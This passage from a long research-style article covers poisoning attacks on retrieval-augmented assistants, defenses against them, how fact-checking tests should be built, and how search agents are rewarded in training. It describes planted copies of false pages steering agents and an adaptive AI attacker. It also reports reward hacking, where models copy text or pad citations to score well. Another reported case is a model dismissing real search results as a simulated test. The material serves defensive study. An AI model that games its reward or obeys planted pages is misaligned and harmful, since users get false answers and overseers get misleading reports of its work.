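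Ten copies of a false date can produce exactly the same ten answers as ten independent reports of a true one. A method that receives only the answers, however it counts them, has to treat both cases alike, so it can't accept the true date and reject the false one.

In a data void, an attacker can succeed with one planted page instead of ten copies. The search might return that page and nine irrelevant ones. The model outputs "I don't know" for each irrelevant page, the program ignores those outputs, and the planted answer wins with the only vote. RobustRAG's keyword version would also accept the planted answer, because its threshold drops when there are fewer usable answers. As in most of the team's tests, only one page in ten is malicious, but here the other nine contain no information about the question.

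Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a robust answer is possible only if useful honest pages outnumber hostile ones. Their guarantee disappeared when five of the ten pages were hostile.

Grouping the pages before the vote would help. RobustRAG can already group pages and take one answer from each group, but it groups pages that are next to each other in the search ranking. A developer could group them by evidence root instead. Ten copies of one source would then get one vote, and the program could report that it had found only one source instead of choosing a winning answer.

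### Later voting methods

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that loses less information. The main model also answers from each page separately, but a second model then checks which answers contradict each other. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't conflict, choosing the set with higher-ranked pages if there is a tie. The main model then reads those pages in full, which works better for long answers than a list of keywords.

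The table gives the percentage of news questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly when given ten pages. The hostile page contained instructions to give a wrong answer. The team reports similar trends for pages that contained false statements instead.

| Method | No attack | Hostile page ranked first | Hostile page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
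| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

When four of ten pages were hostile, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of the news questions correctly, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. ReliabilityRAG's main guarantee covers attacks on up to a fifth of the pages and allows for some mistakes in spotting contradictions. The probability that a hostile page gets past the filter falls as the number of pages grows.

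The system could make fact-checking worse, though. Suppose nine pages copy a false opening date for the footbridge, and the tenth contains the council's minutes with the correct date. The nine copies agree with each other and contradict the minutes, so they form the largest consistent set. The filter would discard the minutes, the only good evidence, before the model wrote its answer. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a consistent majority exists, but in this example the consistent majority is wrong. If the developer grouped the copies as one source before filtering, the two dates would be tied, and the assistant could choose between them by checking which source was in a position to know.

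*PRA-RAG* (2026) and *RAGSentinel* (2026) both offer provable protection, and *PRA-RAG* criticizes the amount of computation RobustRAG needs. *ShieldRAG* (2026) works more like a fact-checker. It gets a candidate answer from each page, uses every candidate in a new search, and writes the final answer from the new evidence. This could expose a false claim about a well-known subject, but if the subject is invented, a search that includes the planted answer would probably find the same page and its copies again.

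Even a filter with a provable guarantee usually compares the retrieved pages only with each other. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) criticizes the defenses it reviews for this, since none of them checks values against an authoritative outside table. In construction, that table might be the official regulations, and for the footbridge it would be the council's minutes.

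### Attacks that adapt to the defense

A filter can do well against known attacks and then fail when an attacker learns how it works. Shen and colleagues tested this on a version of their own system that handles 50 pages. They designed a hostile page that led the model to a vague answer that did not contradict the correct one. When this page ranked first, it got through the filter on 72% of questions, compared with 61% for the ordinary attack. Accuracy didn't fall, because the vague answer was also less misleading. They tested only one attack of this kind and did not try to make it improve over time.

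In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an AI attacker that improves by writing false pages, observing how a search agent responds, and keeping and revising the strategies that work. The defending agent receives descriptions of the strategies the attacker has used. The team ran three rounds against five models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, on questions that require several steps of research.

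The attacks succeeded in 61% to 65% of cases, depending on the round, even after the team had updated the defending agent. In the last round, agents accepted false evidence in about 17% of cases. In another 48%, they noticed a contradiction and gave up although the correct answer was available, which also counted as a successful attack. An attacker can therefore succeed just by making the assistant call a true claim unverified.

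Filters that looked for suspicious keywords or unusual wording hardly helped, because the false pages read like normal text. RobustRAG helped moderately. Telling the agent about the attacker's current strategies helped more, but the benefit varied by model. On one set of 100 questions in the first round, it reduced successful attacks on GLM-5.1 from 69 to 16, but on Qwen-Turbo only from 71 to 60. Real defenders would rarely know an attacker's strategies so precisely.

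Wang and colleagues inserted the false pages directly into the search results, which made the attack easier than it would be for most subjects on the open web, where an attacker would have to outrank established websites. In a data void, the attacker has little to outrank, and few authentic pages contradict the false ones, so the agent would probably be less likely to give up and more likely to accept the false claim.

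## Testing for both believing too much and doubting too much

Safeguards against planted pages can make an assistant doubt too much and reject claims that the evidence supports. A developer who only measures how often the assistant accepts false claims won't notice this error.

### Denying the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, Wired asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had done this, and also asked Perplexity, according to a Wired passage quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. According to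 Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

Wired attributed the errors to old training data, which for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) instead attributes them to the automated decision about whether to search. ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked it the same question on January 5, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Perplexity similarly said that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so may have used less computation on it. The retest doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI could have changed how it handled questions about the raid in the meantime. But missing knowledge alone can't explain such a firm denial.

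A model whose training data ends in 2024 would have no record of the raid whether or not it had happened, so the lack of a record has a likelihood ratio of 1. Without a search, ChatGPT should have answered that it could not confirm or rule out the raid.

### Why models doubt what is true

In late 2025, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* recounts that he showed it articles and images from that year, and it called them fabricated. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet connection at first and accepted the date once it was connected. Some suspicion was reasonable, because a user can make up an article. But people always use a model after its training data ends, often by a year or more, so it should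 treat a later date as normal.

Search doesn't always remove the suspicion. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a blog post from early 2026, quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro wrote before answering. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model wrote that news dated 2026 "screams alternate reality or satire to me." On another question, it wrote that real search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing it. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a tester who read only those would have missed the problem.

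Developers often train and test models with invented web pages, which may teach a model that surprising results are part of an exercise. A reader of the blog post suggested that training to resist hidden instructions in web pages could also be a cause. Both explanations are guesses. The same kind of reasoning appeared in a newer model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, after a July 2026 security incident involving the UK AI Security Institute. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports that one of the model's rarer reasons for thinking its target was simulated was that independent sources all agreed on dates in 2026. The investigators reply that such consistency is evidence against a simulation. A model that reasons this way will doubt a true claim more as more evidence corroborates it.

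Most developers tell the model today's date in its instructions, but this may only partly work. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave fairly small open models a date and then asked what year it was. The models named the given year for 94.6% of 351 dates. The researchers also had the models continue phrases such as "In 2025 there", and recorded the year at which the next verb changed from past tense to present or future. That year matched the given date only 1.7% of the time. A model can therefore state the right year and still write as if it were an earlier one. The study did not test whether this makes models reject real news.

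Fact-checking may teach models to expect falsehoods, because fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. The model in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) followed 85.6% of written justifications for rejecting a claim but only 26.6% of those for accepting one. The paper suggests that the model had learned to assume that claims under scrutiny are false. The comparison was uneven, though, because the researchers had masked words that gave away the verdict, which left telling words like "hoax" in the rejections but made the supporting texts vague. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes a more general cause. Outside evidence persuades a model more when the model already leans toward the same answer, so it is harder to persuade a model that a surprising event really happened.

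Some systems also treat unlikely events as impossible. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a model that labeled a real construction accident fake because a worker's impalement on a steel bar seemed "highly improbable". A second model searched for the accident, found nothing and judged it fabricated, although it might have happened somewhere with little reporting in English. In another case, a model gave a wrong verdict of "fake" partly because it treated February 29, 2024 as a date that never existed.

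### Rejecting correct evidence

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured excessive doubt on a larger scale in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that were too recent for the models' training data. They kept only claims that the models had called false without evidence, then supplied the correct evidence and asked again. In a separate test, they supplied false evidence for claims that the models had judged correctly.

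| Model | Still called a true claim false, given correct evidence | Gave up a correct verdict, given false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B | 3% | 69% |

Llama3-8B has the best score in the first column and the worst in the second, because it tends to accept whatever text it is given. Gemini 2.5 Flash was harder to mislead but rejected about three quarters of the true claims. Phi-4 did badly on both tests and DeepSeek-V3 did fairly well on both, so resisting false claims does not always mean rejecting more true ones. The models could only answer "support" or "refute", so some of the rejections might have been "unverified" if that option had existed.

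All of these models are now old, and there is less evidence about current ones. *ViAdminShift* (2026), from November, asked 16 models about places that Vietnam had merged into others in its 2025 administrative reform. Without a date in their instructions, 12 of the models gave only the outdated answer 89% to 100% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer did so 6% to 70% of the time, which fell to 0% to 38% when their instructions included a date after the reform. So some of the newest models still give outdated answers by default, though telling them the date helps. The models had to answer from memory, so we can't tell how often they would reject a correct search result. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reports that ChatGPT denied in April that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York and withdrew the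 denial in May, but that is one person's conversation.

### Why a test needs true claims

Every story in NPR and NewsGuard's test was false, as in Schlichtkrull's experiment, so an assistant that rejected everything would have got full marks. The 3,995 recent events have the opposite flaw, since an assistant that believed everything would have got full marks on them. A one-sided test can show that an assistant makes one kind of error, but not that it can tell true from false.

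A test set needs more than a few true claims. Pavlíček and colleagues used 100 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a standard fact-checking benchmark, and 66 of them were false. Their system got 65% right, one point less than it would have scored by always answering "refuted".

A single accuracy figure can also hide whether an assistant believes too much or doubts too much. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, gave models short descriptions of evidence and asked whether one thing had caused another. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 68% overall, rejecting 96% of the invalid claims but accepting only 40% of the valid ones. Chang recommends reporting both rates, along with how well a model abstains when the evidence can't settle the question.

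### Matched sets

The best way to tell the two errors apart is to ask about true and false claims whose evidence looks alike. Suppose a tester invents a town whose swimming pool reopened in March. The assistant has to judge either the true claim that the pool reopened in March or a false claim that it reopened in May. The search always returns six pages of similar length.

| Evidence | What the search returns | Right verdict on "March" | Right verdict on "May" |
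|---|---|---|---|
| One root | A stranger's post with the date in the claim, and five pages that don't mention the reopening | Unverified | Unverified |
| Copies of one root | The same post and five pages that reword it | Unverified | Unverified |
| Independent corroboration of the real date | The post, and separate firsthand accounts by the council, a reporter and three swimmers, all giving March | True | False |

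When the assistant sees only the post or its copies, it has equally good evidence for the true and the false claim, so it should give both the same verdict. If the verdicts differ, the assistant may be relying on which month sounds more likely, so the tester should make May the real date in half the sets.

The tester should also include sets in which the only source is excellent, such as the council's signed minutes, and the right verdict is "true". Otherwise an assistant could score well by demanding two sources for every claim.

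Irrelevant pages make weak distractors. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether models can judge if a character in a story would change a belief. Models rejected plausible but insufficient cues less reliably than irrelevant ones. Even MiniMax-M2.5, one of the strongest models, was 46 percentage points better at recognizing sufficient cues than at rejecting plausible but insufficient ones. The copies in the pool example are also plausible but insufficient evidence.

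### Two assistants with the same accuracy

Suppose a tester builds 100 such sets and asks two assistants all 600 questions. Each cell shows how many times out of 100 the assistant answered "true", "unverified" and "false", in that order. "Probably true" counts as "true", and "probably false" as "false".

| Claim and evidence | Right verdict | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, one root | Unverified | 40 / 55 / 5 | 5 / 50 / 45 |
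| False, one root | Unverified | 40 / 55 / 5 | 5 / 50 / 45 |
| True, copies | Unverified | 70 / 30 / 0 | 5 / 45 / 50 |
| False, copies | Unverified | 70 / 30 / 0 | 5 / 45 / 50 |
| True, independent evidence | True | 95 / 5 / 0 | 60 / 15 / 25 |
| False, independent evidence | False | 10 / 10 / 80 | 0 / 5 / 95 |

Assistant A gives 55 + 55 + 30 + 30 + 95 + 80 = 345 right verdicts, and assistant B gives 50 + 50 + 45 + 45 + 60 + 95 = 345. Both are 57.5% accurate.

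The over-acceptance rate here is the share of the 300 false claims that an assistant calls true. For A, this is (40 + 70 + 10) / 300, or 40%. The over-doubt rate is the share of the 300 true claims that an assistant calls false. For B, this is (45 + 50 + 25) / 300, also 40%. The table below adds two programs that each give the same answer for every claim.

| Measure | A | B | Always "false" | Always "unverified" |
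|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.5% | 57.5% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Over-acceptance | 40% | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Over-doubt | 1.7% | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| "Unverified", all questions | 30.8% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| "Unverified", where independent evidence settles the claim | 7.5% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

B endorses only 10 of the 300 false claims, so it looks excellent on those alone. The program that always answers "unverified" has the highest accuracy and makes neither error, but it is useless, and only the last row shows this. Testers should therefore report "unverified" answers separately for questions that the evidence can settle.

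The matched sets also show what each developer needs to fix. A accepts 40% of lone posts, but 70% when the search returns copies that add no evidence, so its developer should group pages by evidence root. Grouping wouldn't help B much, because B rejects a quarter of the true claims even when independent sources confirm them. Its developer should check whether B has the current date and whether it treats a shortage of evidence as proof that a claim is false.

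### Simulated pages or the live web

A tester can put invented pages in a private collection and have the assistant search only that. This gives the tester full control and misleads nobody, but the assistant may recognize that the setting is artificial. If it concludes that its sources are fake, it is right, so it would be unfair to score this as over-doubt. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* acknowledges this difficulty. In its simulated follow-up, Mythos 5 always concluded that the person it was investigating was simulated, while other models often took the person to be real. It is unclear which inference was reasonable.

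The live-web experiments in Abu Dhabi and Shanghai avoided this problem and also tested real search rankings. But anyone can find a page on the live web, and warnings in it may not help, as bixonimania showed. Testers who publish falsehoods should choose subjects on which a mistake would harm no one, name no real people or businesses, and take the pages down soon after the test.

A tester can measure over-doubt on the live web, without publishing anything, by asking about real but obscure facts, such as a date that appears only in a parish council's minutes. To test whether the assistant believes false claims, the tester can insert invented pages into real search results that only the assistant receives. This doesn't test whether the pages would have ranked high enough for the assistant to find them.

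### Separating failed searches from failed judgments

The tester should record whether the assistant searched, whether the evidence was available, whether the search returned it, and whether the model received it, because the final verdict alone doesn't show where the assistant went wrong.

Pavlíček and colleagues traced evidence in this way and found an error that no search could have fixed. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The model received a sentence that contradicted the claim and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but then gave the verdict "supported". An automatic check found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information", so anyone who saw only the final answer would probably have blamed the search.

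Testers should also ask each question several times. When the team repeated identical requests to the same model for all 293 claims, 20 verdicts changed. The changes nearly canceled out, so accuracy on each of the three sets of claims changed by only one claim. A difference of a few points between two assistants may therefore be due to chance.

### Leaked answers

A test of old claims can be too easy because the search finds fact-checks written later, as in the dataset that Glockner and colleagues examined. Restricting the search to pages first published before the earliest fact-check helps, but those pages may have changed since, so archived copies are safer. Full Fact avoided most of this problem by questioning chatbots just before it published its own articles.

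The evidence that comes with a benchmark can also give away the correct verdict. AVeriTeC supplies questions about each claim, with answers by human annotators, and Pavlíček and colleagues warn that these answers can paraphrase a fact-checker's conclusion.

Models may also remember the answer from training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions and concluded that telling them to ignore what they learned after a certain date doesn't reliably work. Invented subjects avoid both kinds of leak until someone publishes the test, so the tester should keep some test sets private.

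Sometimes a system can guess the answer from the wording of the claim. Usmanova and colleagues found that the most accurate system on social media claims about the climate was a small model that read only the claim. It scored 61.8%, better than systems that also read evidence. A tester can check for this by removing all the pages and asking again. In the matched sets, an assistant with no pages should do no better on "March" than on "May".

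### Grading the answers

Human graders are slow, so many testers use a language model to sort answers into "true", "false" and "unverified". Answers can be hard to sort because, as *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found, models correcting a user's false statement often mix agreement with disagreement, which obscures the correction. The grader should therefore answer separate questions about whether the opening endorses the claim, whether any later sentence withdraws the endorsement, and what the answer advises the user to do. The advice matters because, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports, a model can explicitly reject a piece of information and still base its answer on it.

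Even a small grading error can make an assistant appear to have a fault it doesn't have. Suppose an assistant answers "unverified" to every false claim, but the AI grader misreads 10% of these answers as "true". The measured over-acceptance rate would be 10%, although the real rate is zero. To detect this, people should grade a random sample without seeing the AI's grades, and the tester should compare the human and AI grades separately for each verdict.

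### What VEX-Bench measures

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made 5,880 attempts to get seven language models to write false or misleading articles on 60 subjects. An AI judge scored each article from 1 to 5 on how many checkable claims it contained, how much harm it could do, how authoritative its sources looked, how closely it resembled real journalism and how much work it would take to check.

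To check the AI judge, two people scored 100 of the articles from the text alone, and the team compared their scores with the judge's using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when scores match perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Values above 0.8 usually count as reliable and those above 0.667 as tentative. The main judge reached at least the tentative level with both people on every question. Other AI judges did slightly worse with the same instructions, so instructions that work well with one model need to be checked again with another.

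The VEX score multiplies the average of the five ratings by the share of attempts that produced a usable article and the share that the model didn't refuse. When the models had to invent stories, articles from one prompting method averaged 76 out of 100 on the five ratings, but refusals and failures reduced the VEX score to 28. Another method averaged 70 but almost always worked, so it scored 69. The score estimates how much work a model could create for fact-checkers. An article cost 1.5 cents to write on average and 18 cents to check with an AI agent.

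VEX-Bench doesn't test whether an assistant would judge the articles correctly. Good investigative journalism could also get high ratings on all five questions, so the ratings can't separate true articles from false ones. The results are still a useful warning for anyone designing such a test. When models rewrote real articles to make them misleading, the checking agent found support for as many as 83% of the claims, depending on the method, so a grader that only counted true sentences would have passed many of these articles.

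Other benchmarks have different gaps. AVeriTeC has a category for claims that the evidence can't settle, but only seven of the 100 claims that Pavlíček and colleagues used were in it. They report that in a recent AVeriTeC competition, no system scored above 0.1 on that category or on the one for conflicting evidence. Sun and colleagues tested both errors but allowed no "unverified" verdict and left out cases in which the retrieved sources disagree. None of these tests compares copies of one source with the same number of independent sources, which is the purpose of a separate benchmark for source independence.

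## Training models to doubt in proportion to the evidence

Developers mostly train search agents, the models that do an assistant's searching, by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The program usually checks only whether the final answer matches a known correct one, so a correct answer based on three copies of one page earns the same reward as one based on two independent reports.

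*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four answers all name the correct year, 1945, and all get full marks. One answer cites two independent sources, and another cites three pages that trace back to the same source. A third ignores a page that disagrees, and the fourth cites a page that disagrees as support.

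### What rewarding correct answers teaches

On ordinary training questions, careless habits do a model little harm, because nobody has planted false copies among the pages. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, measured the effect of planting them, using 1,114 questions that usually take more than one search of Wikipedia to answer. One question was when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered publishing. According to Wikipedia, Flannery worked for William Randolph Hearst, who entered publishing in 1887. The team left those articles in place and added eight paraphrases of a bare claim that the year was 1890. Search-R1, an agent trained on correct answers, searched once, got three of the planted passages and answered 1890. A second search, for Hearst, would have found the right year.

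Eight copies made the models abandon 58% to 73% of the answers they had got right without them. For a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the share was 59%, and it rose to 68% after the team trained the model with a reward for correct answers. The training reduced the model's willingness to abstain even more. When the team deleted the passages that gave the answer, the original model declined to answer 47% of the time, compared with only 3% to 14% for the trained model. The reward encourages guessing because a model that doesn't know the answer can earn it only by guessing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that any outcome-based reward that gives no credit for abstaining will have this effect.

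The copies worked mainly by filling the top search results. Agents gave the false answer in 25% to 34% of cases when they found the original passage, and in 70% to 85% when they missed it. Some of that gap may exist because the original is easier to find for easier questions. Forcing Search-R1 to search at least three times did not fix the problem. It found the original about twice as often but still switched to the false answer in 56% of cases.

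### Six checks on the evidence behind an answer

Zhao and colleagues propose directly rewarding the use of evidence. A language model judge reads the question, the retrieved pages and the answer with its citations, then works through six checks. It stops at the first check the answer fails and labels the answer with that check's number. An answer that passes all six is labeled 7.

The team first audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, an assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had already passed Tencent's own check for correctness.

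| Check | Label if the answer fails | Yuanbao answers that stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| Does the main claim cite a retrieved page on the same subject? | 1 | 23 |
| Do at least two cited pages support it? | 2 | 4 |
| Do those pages have at least two evidence roots? | 3 | 85 |
| If the pages conflict, does the answer acknowledge it? | 4 | 32 |
| If they agree, does the answer keep to what they support? If they conflict, does it attribute each position to its source? | 5 | 25 |
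| If they conflict, does it weigh them by authority, date and consistency? | 6 | 2 |
| Passed every check | 7 | 85 |

(The audit used a slightly earlier version, which applied the sixth check to pages that agreed as well.)

Answers failed most often at the third check, where 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that shared a single root. The judge counts several channels of one organization as one root, and it must list the pages under each root so a person can review the grouping.

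The answers in the 33.2% were correct as far as Tencent could tell, so the figure is not an error rate. One excellent source can be enough. The third check also fails answers that tell the reader their sources share an origin, so the figure includes answers that would not mislead anyone. The data are mostly Chinese and come from one service, and the team warns against assuming the same rate elsewhere.

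### Teaching a small model to judge

Only 21 of the 256 answers reached the check on attributing a conflict, far too few to train or test a judge. So the team made its own cases from real questions and the pages retrieved for them. The team added a second independent report or a contradictory one where a case needed it, then rewrote the answer so that it would fail at a chosen check or pass them all.

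This produced 1,856 test cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the intended result for 1,718 of them, and two other leading models then tried to reproduce the judge's whole path through the checks. Human experts removed 332 cases whose labels they disagreed with and 226 that were too easy, leaving 1,160. Two AI judges agree on 692 of these, and only one supports the other 468.

The team chose Qwen3-4B as the judge, a model small enough to score every attempt during training. Before it was trained as a judge, it gave the exact label in 38.3% of the test cases. Training it to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, using only examples that had reached the right verdict, raised its accuracy to 54.7%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts then raised it to 83.9%. Without the imitation stage, reinforcement learning reached only 73.5%. The best model without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash,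 scored 86.6%, but it is 80 times larger and generated more than six times as much text per judgment.

When the team trained the same model on the same number of ordinary answers, its accuracy was 12.6 points lower than with constructed cases and reinforcement learning alone. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the difference was 20.2 points.

### What the reward changed

The team then used the small judge to train an answering model, Qwen3-8B. The model received a question and a fixed set of pages, and only wrote the answer. Its reward was the judge's label, rescaled linearly from 1–7 to 0–1. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the model's answers to 512 questions from before and after training.

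| Label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 186 | 42 | 123 | 63 | 53 | 20 | 25 | 2.83 |
| After | 20 | 4 | 172 | 110 | 123 | 33 | 50 | 4.19 |

Much of this improvement came from citing anything relevant. Before training, answers that passed the first check had an average label of 3.9. If the model had learned only to pass that check, and passing answers had still averaged 3.9, the overall mean would have risen to about 3.8, which would account for roughly two thirds of the gain.

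Training made the model modestly better at citing independent sources. Among answers that reached the third check, the share that failed by citing several pages that traced back to a single source fell from 43% to 35%. The number of these failures still rose, from 123 to 172, because far more answers reached that check after training.

Gemini was a different model from the judge that supplied the reward, but it applied the same six checks, so its scores couldn't reveal a fault in those checks. Zhao and colleagues did not reward factual accuracy and do not claim to have improved it. An answer can score 7 and still be false if its independent sources are wrong.

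### The honest ceiling

If every page about a subject traces back to one press release, a truthful answer can't cite two independent roots, so it can't score above 3. Zhao and colleagues call this limit the honest ceiling. If an answer scores higher, either the judge misread the pages or the answering model has learned to make copies look independent.

The paper describes sorting the evaluation questions by this ceiling to look for gaming, but doesn't report in its results or appendices how many answers exceeded it. The number of answers scoring above 3 rose from 161 to 316, and without the ceiling results we can't tell how many of the gains are genuine. Developers who use such a reward should run this check throughout training and have a person read every answer that scores above its ceiling.

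The scale also rewards the model for citing copies of the same source, a fault that the ceiling would not reveal. An answer that cites only the press release scores 2 and gets a reward of 0.17, while one that also cites two copies of it scores 3 and gets 0.33. Answers with a single source almost disappeared from the results, which is consistent with this incentive but doesn't prove that the model was padding its citations.

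The reward also can't train a model to give the best answer to a question with only one source. Neither the poor answer about Noctavel, the imaginary sleeping capsule, nor the good one, which admitted that everything came from the seller, could score above 3. A developer could instead compare each answer's score with the highest score its pages allow, and give full marks to an answer that correctly reports that all its evidence comes from one source. Nobody has yet shown how well this works.

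### Other rewards that models learn to game

A common alternative is to reward a model for the share of its answer's sentences that the retrieved pages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that models exploit this reward by copying, because a sentence taken word for word from a page is almost certain to count as supported. Training raised the copied share of Qwen3.5-9B's text from 39% to 73% and shortened its answers from 74 words to 14. The reward rose nearly to its maximum, while the share of answers containing the correct facts fell from 46% to 28%.

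Penalizing copying led the model to decline 65% of the questions and fill its answers with sentences that needed no evidence, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Pham and colleagues got better results by giving credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that added something to the question and that the pages supported. Across their tests, this cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by a median of 38% and produced a median of 46% more supported ones. Two AI judges rated the complete answers about as good as the original model's, so readers may not notice much improvement.

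Even this version would give full credit to an accurate paraphrase of Germain's false hot dog article, because it rewards faithfulness to the page.

Rewarding agreement between models is risky for a similar reason. In some systems, one model writes practice questions with answers, another tries to solve them, and the first model's reward depends on how often the second agrees. *False Frontiers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked such a system against the source documents. The solver had learned mistakes from the question writer and then confirmed them. Over three rounds, the share of cases in which both models gave the same wrong answer grew from under 0.5% to 6.1% for a small model and 8.8% for a larger one.

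Checking each question with six more samples from the same model helped only a little, and using a separate solver trained on the same documents didn't help. A solver that had never trained on answers drawn from the document in question reduced false agreement to 3.0% and 3.7%. Agreement between solvers that learned from the same document isn't independent confirmation, just as several copies of one source aren't.

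### When a verdict is worth giving

A developer can make abstention worthwhile by penalizing wrong verdicts. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong verdict costs c. If the model's verdict has a probability p of being right, its average reward is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, the threshold is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 3, it is 75%.

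The earlier claim had a 31% chance of being true after one report. With a penalty of 3, answering "true" would score 0.31 − 3 × 0.69, or about −1.8 on average, and answering "false" would score 0.69 − 3 × 0.31, or about −0.2. Both are negative, so the model should abstain and call the claim unverified. After a thorough search found no other report, the probability fell to 4%. Answering "false" would then score 0.96 − 3 × 0.04, or 0.84 on average, so the model should give that answer.

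The rule works only if the model counts its sources correctly. If it treats two copies of the report as independent sources, its estimate of the probability that the claim is true rises from 31% to 88%, and it will confidently answer "true". The penalty will eventually discourage this, but only if the training questions include false claims with many copies.

The two kinds of wrong verdict can also have different penalties. If the penalty is 3 for wrongly answering "true" and 1 for wrongly answering "false", the model should answer "false" whenever the claim is less than 50% likely to be true, including the claim at 31%. A developer who worries mainly about spreading falsehoods might choose such penalties and end up with a model that rejects many true claims.

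### Why small rewards for abstaining can go wrong

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. Setting the abstention reward at 0.05 should make a model abstain only when it is less than 5% confident. But when they trained a search agent this way from scratch, it abstained on 99.9% of the questions.

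The training method probably contributed. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares several attempts at the same question. It subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Yang and colleagues prove that this division can cancel out the size of the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model makes six attempts at a question, abstaining in two and answering wrongly in four. The abstentions get an adjusted score of +1.41 and the wrong answers get −0.71, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 3. A larger penalty therefore gives no stronger incentive to abstain when no attempt succeeds, which happens often with an untrained agent.

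Yang and colleagues saw this in practice. With a penalty of 0.1, abstaining should be worthwhile only below 9% confidence, but standard GRPO raised abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 training steps. They avoided this by subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation.

Zhang and colleagues first estimate how often the model can answer each training question, then give a larger reward for abstaining on the ones it usually gets wrong. At their preferred setting, the reward for abstaining is about 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right one time in twenty. They also adjust the reward during training if the model abstains too much or too little. The agent's refusals rose from 1% to 19%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 56% to 66%. Its overall accuracy fell by only 2 points. *BAPO*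 (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same danger by suspending the reward for "I don't know" early in training, so that the model first learns to search.

However, the improvement may not carry over to other settings. Yang and colleagues ran Zhang's published agent on questions whose answers they had deleted, and it almost never abstained. On one test set, it was still requesting another search in 60% of these cases when it reached the limit of four, and doubling the limit barely changed this. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they ran the agent in its original format. The improvement may also fail to carry over because Zhang's reward depends on how hard a question is for the model, not how good the evidence is. A model might find a question about a new product easy because one planted page answers it clearly.

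An agent can also fail to answer when it has enough evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) found that Search-R1 answered in only 8.5% of the situations where it already had complete evidence, although it was more accurate than the other trained agents when it did answer. Training on correct answers had not taught Search-R1 when to stop searching, and it is the same agent that accepted 1890 as Hearst's year after one search.

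### Removing the evidence

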